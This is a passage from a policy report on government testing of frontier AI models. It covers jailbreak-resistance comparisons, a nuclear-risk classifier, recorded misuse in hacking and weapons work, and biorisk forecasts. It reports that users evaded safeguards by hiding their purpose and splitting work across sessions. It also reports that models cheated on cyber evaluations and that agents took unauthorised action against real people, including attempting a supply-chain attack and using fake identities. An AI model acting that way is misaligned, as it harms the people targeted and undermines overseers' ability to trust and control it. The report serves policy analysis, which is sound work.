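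Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated these from the NNSA's examples, and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The test used more than 300 invented conversations, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

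The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all conversations correctly. Since its only errors were missed harmful conversations, these figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be about 220 harmful conversations, of which it missed about 11, and 80 harmless ones.

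Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if the classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent. In ordinary use, almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is harmless, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics are harmful, and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would catch nine or ten harmful conversations and raise about 100 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be mistaken.

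Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Nobody can measure what share of real attempts it catches, because that would require knowing how many it missed.

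This case is the clearest example of what a state can add, because no company could lawfully have assembled the NNSA's knowledge. It is less clear how much danger the classifier removes. Someone who wants a nuclear bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely, so a model's advice probably adds less risk here than in biology. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is already in published papers, so officials control less of it. The method of passing on a list of warning signs without the secrets behind it could still work in other fields. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

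### How long safeguards hold out

AISI has tested several competing developers' models, so it can make comparisons that no single developer could. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined, but that the time its experts needed varied enormously. Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, gave similar figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

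| What AISI compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes (earlier model) | More than 7 hours (later model) |
| One model's safeguards against different kinds of misuse | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological requests) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

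The first comparison suggests that some developers' biological safeguards became about 40 times harder to break in six months. But it covers only two models, and the time needed to break a safeguard depends on what the attackers already know. AISI broke the earlier model's safeguards with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later model. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and expected attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improved.

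Seven hours of work would not stop a determined group with its own expert. It might stop a novice, who AISI thinks would need far longer, and anyone whose account the developer bans before they finish. There was hardly any such protection against most other kinds of harmful request.

AISI also found that more capable models were not much harder to attack. In a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Safeguards improved mainly where a company had spent money and effort on them, so developers can't rely on more capable models to solve the problem.

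A comparison like this could put pressure on the weakest developers, but AISI did not name the models, so customers can't use the results to choose a safer product and the public can't tell which companies have fallen behind. But companies might be less willing to give AISI access if it ranked developers publicly.

### GPT-5.5 and other tests in 2026

In April 2026, AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times and released the model, even though a configuration problem in the version it had sent AISI had kept the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

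Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the problem was fixed, and that no developer has to listen to the testers. OpenAI did have some evidence, since its final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak confirmed by other outside red-teamers it had hired or invited. But that doesn't replace a retest by the people who broke the earlier safeguards. Transformer acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans accounts.

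CAISI, with help from other parts of the US government, tested whether the same model could assist biology experts in hypothetical situations relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in ability over a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. Officials' knowledge of foreign weapons programmes may have helped them choose realistic situations, but the published summary is too short to show whether it did. OpenAI continued to treat the model as highly capable in biology, so the result doesn't mean that it was harmless.

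AISI has published more of its work in 2026 than before. Its reports include evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI evaluated Kimi K3 with CAISI, and they found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. In February, AISI described an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models was an effective safeguard, although further training might undo it.

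Other reports in 2026 exposed problems with testing itself. AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret. During one routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its tests. The incident shows that a government's tests can create some of the danger they are meant to reduce, even though no one had set out to misuse the model.

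### What the public record leaves out

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that the public had not yet seen. Outsiders can't tell whether most of these evaluations uncovered serious flaws or only two or three did. Government testing would look indispensable in the first case, but in the second, developers might reasonably ask whether the other evaluations were worth the effort.

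The British record has a similar gap. Raconteur, a business publication, noted that AISI had published only two detailed evaluations after testing 22 models. AISI's December 2025 report covered more than 30 systems but mostly gave combined results without naming the systems.

The companies also chose most of the examples the partnership is known for. When they published their accounts in September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed the work but referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings. NIST did the same. Both companies mostly described flaws they had already fixed. A company has little reason to publicise a flaw it decided to ignore, and neither side gains much from announcing a test that found nothing. Testers may also hold back criticism to keep their access.

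This selection makes it impossible to estimate how often government tests lead to a useful change. It casts little doubt on the individual findings, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent flaws in their own safeguards. OpenAI also disclosed the unflattering fact that AISI had been unable to verify the fix to GPT-5.5.

Institutes also have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on a jailbreak could help criminals, and a report on weapons knowledge could reveal classified information. But neither reason prevents an institute from publishing how many tests it has done, how many found a serious flaw, and how many fixes it was able to check.

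### Whether private testers would have found the same flaws

Developers also use private testers, so the value of a government test depends on what it adds to their work. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns. OpenAI has not said whether those testers found any of the weaknesses AISI reported, or any that AISI missed.

The tests of GPT-5.5 allow a partial comparison of government and private testing. AISI and the private security company Irregular both concluded that the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, so on that question the government test mainly confirmed the private one. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal improvement over a slightly older model. AISI and OpenAI's other red-teamers both found jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they were the same ones. SecureBio, which tested the model's biological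 knowledge, did not systematically try to break its safeguards.

Private researchers have reached some of the same conclusions as government testers about what models can do. AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Scale AI and SecureBio's study of novices found a similar odds ratio on a different set of biology tasks. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that measuring uplift requires a government laboratory.

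A fairer comparison would give a public team and a private team the same version of a model, the same documents and the same number of hours. Neither team would see the other's findings until both had finished. Judges who didn't know which team had found each flaw would rate how serious it was. If the public team found serious flaws that the private team missed, the developer could examine whether the public team had used secret knowledge or was just more skilled. Several comparisons would be necessary, since a single brilliant tester could decide the result of any one of them.

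Officials would get an earlier warning by taking part in testing, even if private testers did equally well. A private firm normally reports to the developer that hired it, and the developer decides what to pass on. But the published accounts of these tests deal almost entirely with how developers responded, so it is unclear how often a finding led officials to warn anyone else.

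## Recorded misuse, forecasts and surveys

People have used language models for espionage, extortion and weapons development. But none of the worst cases Anthropic has disclosed killed 1,000 people or caused tens of billions of pounds in damage, and neither did a $6.3 billion theft from a cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026. Four years is too short a record to distinguish a yearly risk of one in 100 from one in 10,000, so researchers have also asked experts to forecast the risk.

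### Hacking with a model's help

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from scouting the targets to gathering the data.

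A team that did 10 to 20 per cent of the work itself could have attacked five to ten times as many targets if staff time had been its only limit. But a state's hackers could have broken into some of these organisations without a model, so the model's share of the work doesn't measure uplift.

Criminals and lone activists have since adopted the same method, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

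One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took millions of payment card records from a technology company. They also claimed they could control the electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. That comes closest to an attack on infrastructure, but extortionists have a reason to exaggerate.

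Some of the attackers were not experienced professionals. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates. In a single month, one of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment, all unknown to the manufacturers. A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

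Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It judges uplift by how much a model adds to an attack's speed, scale and depth. Its investigators can see what the model did, so its judgement is well informed, but they have no comparison group of similar attackers without a model.

### The Binance theft

The largest loss came from an attack in which AI played a small part. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denied it.

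*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that took five months. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They interviewed him for a post at a company that didn't exist, then sent him a coding test containing malware.

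On 20 October, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that authorises transfers and began emptying the exchange's wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." The hackers may still have used one, for example to write the fake recruiter's messages, but Binance's investigators would have trouble finding that out from the exchange's own computers.

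The theft belongs in the National Risk Register's "significant" category, for damage in the billions of pounds. It would have had to be about twice as large to reach even £10 billion. By 3 November, investigators and companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.45 billion missing. This figure may leave out further harm. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that stolen cryptocurrency is a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes.

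Testing a frontier model before its release would probably not have prevented this theft. The hackers exploited the access that Binance had given its tools and staff. An intruder can still make use of a well-behaved model that has too much access.

### Weapons and dangerous biology

Anthropic also found people using Claude to develop weapons. A team in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests but let others through, partly because the team hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The team test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed.

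In another case, freelancers in Russia built software for a swarm of armed drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Both groups already had relevant expertise and equipment, so the models mostly saved them programming work.

The five biological cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, researchers asked Claude for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, which they planned to do at a military institute. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. The researchers were customers of a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude. The platform's developer later changed it to send such questions to a rival company's more permissive model.

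Filters also limited the help a researcher got while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models refused, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models, which helped with data analysis, planning and editing. In a third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

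In the last two cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. The company concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological help only to users it had vetted. It did not think the cases showed that a biological attack was imminent.

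| Case | What AI did | Known harm | Approximate level on the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-linked campaign, 2025 | 80–90% of the intrusion work | About 30 organisations targeted | Unknown, as no cost estimate exists |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Automated most steps, including rewriting malware | Stolen government and company data | Unknown, as no cost estimate exists |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Helped the hackers reach two developers' systems | About $6.3 billion stolen, part of it later frozen | Significant |
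| Yemeni rocket team | Wrote guidance software | None recorded; the field test failed | Below the scale |
| Five biological cases | Ranged from editing to planning research | None recorded | Below the scale |

The register's scale is better suited to floods and explosions than to espionage. For example, the Russian group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. If the theft leads to deaths, they will occur later, on a battlefield, and nobody is likely to trace them back to a language model.

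### Four years without a catastrophe

Suppose there has been no catastrophic misuse of language models in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If such attacks occur independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 0.75. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about three attacks every four years.

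Hardly anyone believes the rate is that high, so the clean record does little to narrow the range of plausible estimates. The chance of four clean years would be 99.6 per cent if the true yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, and 94 per cent if it were 1.5 per cent. Lowering the upper limit to 1.5 per cent would take about 200 clean years, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

Even the upper limit of three-quarters of a catastrophe a year holds only if the risk has stayed the same, and the models of 2022 could do much less than those of 2026. If only the past year is a fair guide to the present, the limit rises to three a year. The record is still evidence against the expectation that ChatGPT would bring a series of disasters within months.

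Smaller attacks and near misses are more common than catastrophes, so counting them would reveal a change in the risk much sooner. But the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Companies' figures are a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but one attacker may use many accounts and others may go undetected. A rise in bans could mean more attacks or better detection. Anthropic also chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't representative.

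### What developers and governments can see

After an attack, investigators can examine the malware on the victim's computers, but they often can't tell whether a model wrote it. If one did, its developer may have a record of the whole conversation. Anthropic observes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programmes, often from recovered hardware. An AI developer can now sometimes see the engineering work as it happens.

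Developers cannot see what users do after moving to other systems. The Yemeni team had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A Chinese researcher developing software to attack air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network. Developers also agree not to keep records of some customers' conversations, and the virologists' platform used a service with those terms to hide what its users asked.

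A developer may also be unable to judge a user's intent from the conversation. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Officials may know from other intelligence who funds a laboratory or what else it is doing. They could also help in cases like that of a Russian buyer who used Claude to get around European export controls. Each of the buyer's requests, for a price or a list of suppliers, looked ordinary.

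These cases are a good argument for governments and developers to exchange information about suspicious users. They are weaker evidence for testing models before release, since much of the relevant information appears only once people start using the models. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities in several cases, but it doesn't say whether the authorities learned anything new. Sharing can also expose private or commercial secrets in customers' conversations.

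Even banning a user may stop them only briefly. The platform serving virologists regained access to Claude within days of the ban in May 2026. An agency with legal powers could investigate the people running such a service if they were in its jurisdiction. But the users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, so American or British officials might not have been able to do much more than the company.

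### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

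The participants then considered thirteen abilities that language models might have by early 2026. One was troubleshooting laboratory experiments as well as the best of several teams of virologists. The median expert estimated that the yearly risk would be 1.5 per cent if a model could do this, five times the earlier estimate. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants didn't expect a model to reach that level until after 2030, but when the researchers and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3, they found that it already had. The level was based on a written test, not laboratory work.

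In a separate question, experts considered what would happen if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate rose to 1.25 per cent, but fell to 0.4 per cent if governments and companies took two precautions. The first, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was to keep frontier models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks. The second was for major economies to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

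Multiplying each probability by 100,000 deaths, the smallest epidemic that counts, gives a minimum for the expected toll:

| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Minimum expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| A model matches the best team of virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with both precautions | 0.4% | 400 |

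On these figures, the precautions would save at least 850 expected lives a year and remove almost nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. But the 0.4 per cent figure is for both precautions together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from AI developers and how much from DNA companies. Screening DNA orders is one of the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to restrictions on models.

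The forecast also assumes much stricter precautions than a voluntary testing agreement, since the first would rule out new open-weight frontier models. Nobody asked the experts to estimate how far government testing would reduce the risk.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of capability tests into an estimate of risk. It suggests that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1 per cent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those numbers imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 100,000, the same rise would add only 850 expected deaths a year, so the result depends at least as much on the assumed death toll as on what AI can do.

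### How far to trust the forecasts

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters after o3 had passed the virology test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, not 1.5 per cent. This was a different group, and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which if anything should have made the estimate slightly higher. People may overestimate how much a future milestone would change their minds, or they may decide once a model passes a test that the test was less important than they had thought.

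The 77 estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter were 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter were 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. The estimates also covered accidental releases from laboratories, so the risk of deliberate misuse alone must be lower than the total.

These forecasters also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, and most overestimated how much the models would help. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with models would finish the three main tasks, but only 5 per cent did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent, while the superforecasters' median was 16 per cent. In the earlier study, by contrast, most participants had underestimated the models, expecting them to take years longer than they did to match virologists on a written test.

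After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent, and the answers were closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about the risk.

Nobody can check these probabilities against events any time soon, because even over ten years the most likely outcome under either estimate is no such epidemic. A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent gives a 3 per cent chance of at least one in that time, and a yearly risk of 1.5 per cent gives a 14 per cent chance.

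The forecasts are more useful for comparing precautions than for setting a budget. If the experts overestimated every probability tenfold, the two precautions would save an expected 85 lives a year instead of 850, but they would still remove most of the risk that AI had added. Even that conclusion relies on the experts' judgement of how well the precautions would work, and nobody has tested that judgement against a real attacker.

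### What the public can be asked

Opinion polls can't make up for the lack of evidence about how likely an AI-assisted attack is, because most people know even less than the experts about how hard it is to make a virus. If most people feared such an attack, that would show how they felt and perhaps what they had read.

Support for a policy also depends on what the survey question mentions. "Should the government test powerful AI models before their release?" implies a benefit and mentions no drawbacks. People might answer differently if told that testing would delay useful products, take specialists away from fighting fraud, or let companies ignore the results. They may also be thinking of other dangers, such as bias or job losses, so general support for regulating AI isn't necessarily support for work to prevent its use in making biological weapons.

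Polls are better suited to finding out how much risk people will accept and what they would give up to reduce it. Those are questions of value, on which experts have no special authority. A pollster could ask whether people would wait an extra month for new models if this halved a yearly risk of one in 1,000. But people often give much the same answer when the risk is one in 100,000.

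## How cooperation has worked in Britain and the United States since 2023

Since 2023, voluntary agreements have given British and American officials early access to many leading models, and the agreements survived a change of government in both countries. They became less dependable in 2026, when the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. By December, US officials had considerable influence over who could use the most capable models, although no law let them license a release.

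### Promises in 2023 and slow access

AISI grew out of a taskforce with a different purpose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Rishi Sunak's government first set aside £100 million to build up British AI and encourage people to use it. In May 2023, Sunak met the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who discussed catastrophic risks and suggested that Britain lead an international summit. The government turned the taskforce towards safety in June and made it a permanent institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

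At Bletchley, governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models. Six months later, at a second summit in Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised to write safety frameworks explaining how they would keep risks tolerable. Sunak said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he refused to rush into regulation.

Politico reported in spring 2024 that, despite their promises, several leading companies had still not let AISI test a model before its release. By the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had examined new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies eventually cooperated without a law, but their public promise at a summit had left them free to decide when.

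AISI's early work is evidence against the claim that governments are too slow and unskilled to test AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Clark had reason to stay on good terms with the British government, but he also said specifically that AISI began large-scale tests as soon as Anthropic gave it a model.

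The government made less progress on legislation. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, criticised Sunak for inaction and called for binding requirements on the companies building powerful AI. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, won the election and made Kyle technology secretary, but had not introduced them a year later. As technology secretary, Kyle spoke of approaching the companies with humility, because some invested more in innovation than the entire British state. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing American investment. If so, the companies influenced policy without having to capture the testers.

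### Agreements that outlasted a presidency

In the United States, the voluntary arrangements lasted longer than the compulsory ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests, but President Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025. The testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed with NIST in August 2024 remained in place.

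This doesn't show that promises are generally more reliable than laws, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, while repealing an Act of Congress is much harder. The agreements also left out some frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

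Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute to reflect its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle's department would deal with elsewhere. Kyle also told the institute to test open and closed models from any country, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

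The change made AISI better suited to preventing catastrophic misuse, but it also gives some support to the objection that such work can draw attention away from present harms. Kyle listed other government projects on bias but did not give their funding or staffing, so his list does not show whether they were an adequate replacement.

The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its purpose changed. When it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI was now supposed to help the government understand international competition in AI as well as the models' dangers, and to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government. This combination of roles may make it harder for CAISI to publish an embarrassing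 result about an American company, though being useful to industry may help it get access to models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a new order on AI security on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI raises new national security problems. The operative parts are as follows:

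| Clause | What it provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and (b) | Officials strengthen the cyber defences of military and other national security systems | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Officials issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools | 30 days |
| 2(d) | The Treasury and other agencies form a clearinghouse with companies to find software flaws and distribute patches | 30 days |
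| 2(e) and (f) | Officials look for grant money for AI that detects flaws, and hire more cyber specialists | 30 and 60 days |
| 3(a) | Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models" | 60 days |
| 3(b) | Agencies design a voluntary framework for early access to those models | 60 days |
| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models | None |
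| 4 | Prosecutors give priority to people who use AI to break into computers | None |

Section 3 matters most for cooperation with developers. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models pass the threshold. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which it and the government choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure and could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

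The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so officials may have it for more than 30 days before the public does. Even so, that is little time to repair safeguards, which took AISI and OpenAI several months in 2025.

The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could greatly help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not meet it. For biology, where the potential death toll is highest, the government still relies on CAISI's separate agreements with developers.

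Ropes & Gray, a law firm, points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, since the criteria are secret. The public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may be reluctant to give a model to an American intelligence agency. And if trusted partners receive a powerful model before their competitors do, being chosen as a partner could be worth a lot of money.

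The government has good reason to keep some of its test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them and attackers could learn what officials fear most. There seems to be less reason to conceal the general standard. The government could tell companies that a model falls under the standard if it can break into a well-defended network on its own, without revealing which network the testers used.

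The Congressional Research Service identifies other weaknesses. A major developer might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find some risks. Storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would make those systems attractive to hackers. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the following year's budget.

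### A framework the public couldn't read

As the deadline approached, outsiders still didn't know how the reviews would work. At the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the open questions, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was really voluntary. A few days later, a White House official said the framework was complete, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but the government did not publish it. In June, officials had also reportedly limited what CAISI could publish.

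*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department was running the reviews and had used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So the government built a working system within a few months, without a new agency or law. But outsiders can't check what officials promised the companies, how long a review takes or what happens when it goes badly.

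Keeping the rules of a review secret is harder to justify than keeping a jailbreak secret, because publishing the rules would mostly help developers, legislators and the press hold officials to them. Without the rules, outsiders cannot easily tell a fair review from one that favours a particular company.

### Pressure on Anthropic

Two episodes in 2026 tested the fear that a government would use its power over developers for purposes other than preventing misuse. The first began as a contract dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this case as a warning about state control.

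Neither of Anthropic's conditions concerned criminal misuse of its models. The dispute is good evidence that officials will put pressure on a developer over an unrelated disagreement. It did not end the company's cooperation on testing, since Anthropic's models later went through the Commerce Department's reviews, but it may have made other companies more cautious about refusing a request.

In the second episode, the government responded to a model's abilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills, reportedly through an export-control letter in June. Bloomberg later reported that the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. American export controls can apply to foreigners inside the United States as well as to sales abroad, so a company with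 foreign customers or staff may find it easier to withdraw a model from everyone than to check who is using it.

The suspension shows that the government could already stop a release, even though section 3(c) of its own order leaves out that power. Export controls are a crude way to prevent an attack, because they exist to keep technology away from foreigners and the attacker may be an American citizen. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the episode would affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer might cooperate more readily to avoid such a letter, or it might tell officials less about what its next model can do.

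### American testers first

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had unusually strong reasons to test this model, because Anthropic itself concluded that Mythos 5.1 could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

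Early reports presented the exclusion as Anthropic's decision. In July, AISI had reported that an earlier version, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not explained the exclusion or linked it to that finding. Readers could reasonably have suspected that the company was punishing AISI for its criticism.

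A different explanation appeared two weeks later. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, as summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received them, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

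That last claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access, unless American testers had previously finished early enough for AISI to run its own tests before release. The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find flaws in government networks becomes riskier as more people get access to it. But Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations, and it is not obvious why a British government laboratory with years of experience handling such models would be a greater risk than they were.

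The request also seems to have affected models that went on general release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get them until US authorities had finished. AISI could still use the public versions like anybody else, but it stood to lose the special versions without safeguards and the time before release, when a developer can still fix a flaw easily.

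The dispute was fairly short. On 11 October, about a month after the news about Mythos 5.1, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House had changed its mind. Neither government has an obvious way to prevent another such dispute.

The companies' own government caused this interruption, not the changes of company leadership that the Lords committee had worried about. A British law requiring access might not have prevented it, since a company cannot obey two governments that give it opposite instructions. Britain's access to American models depends at least as much on relations with Washington as on developers' goodwill.

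### Questions from Parliament

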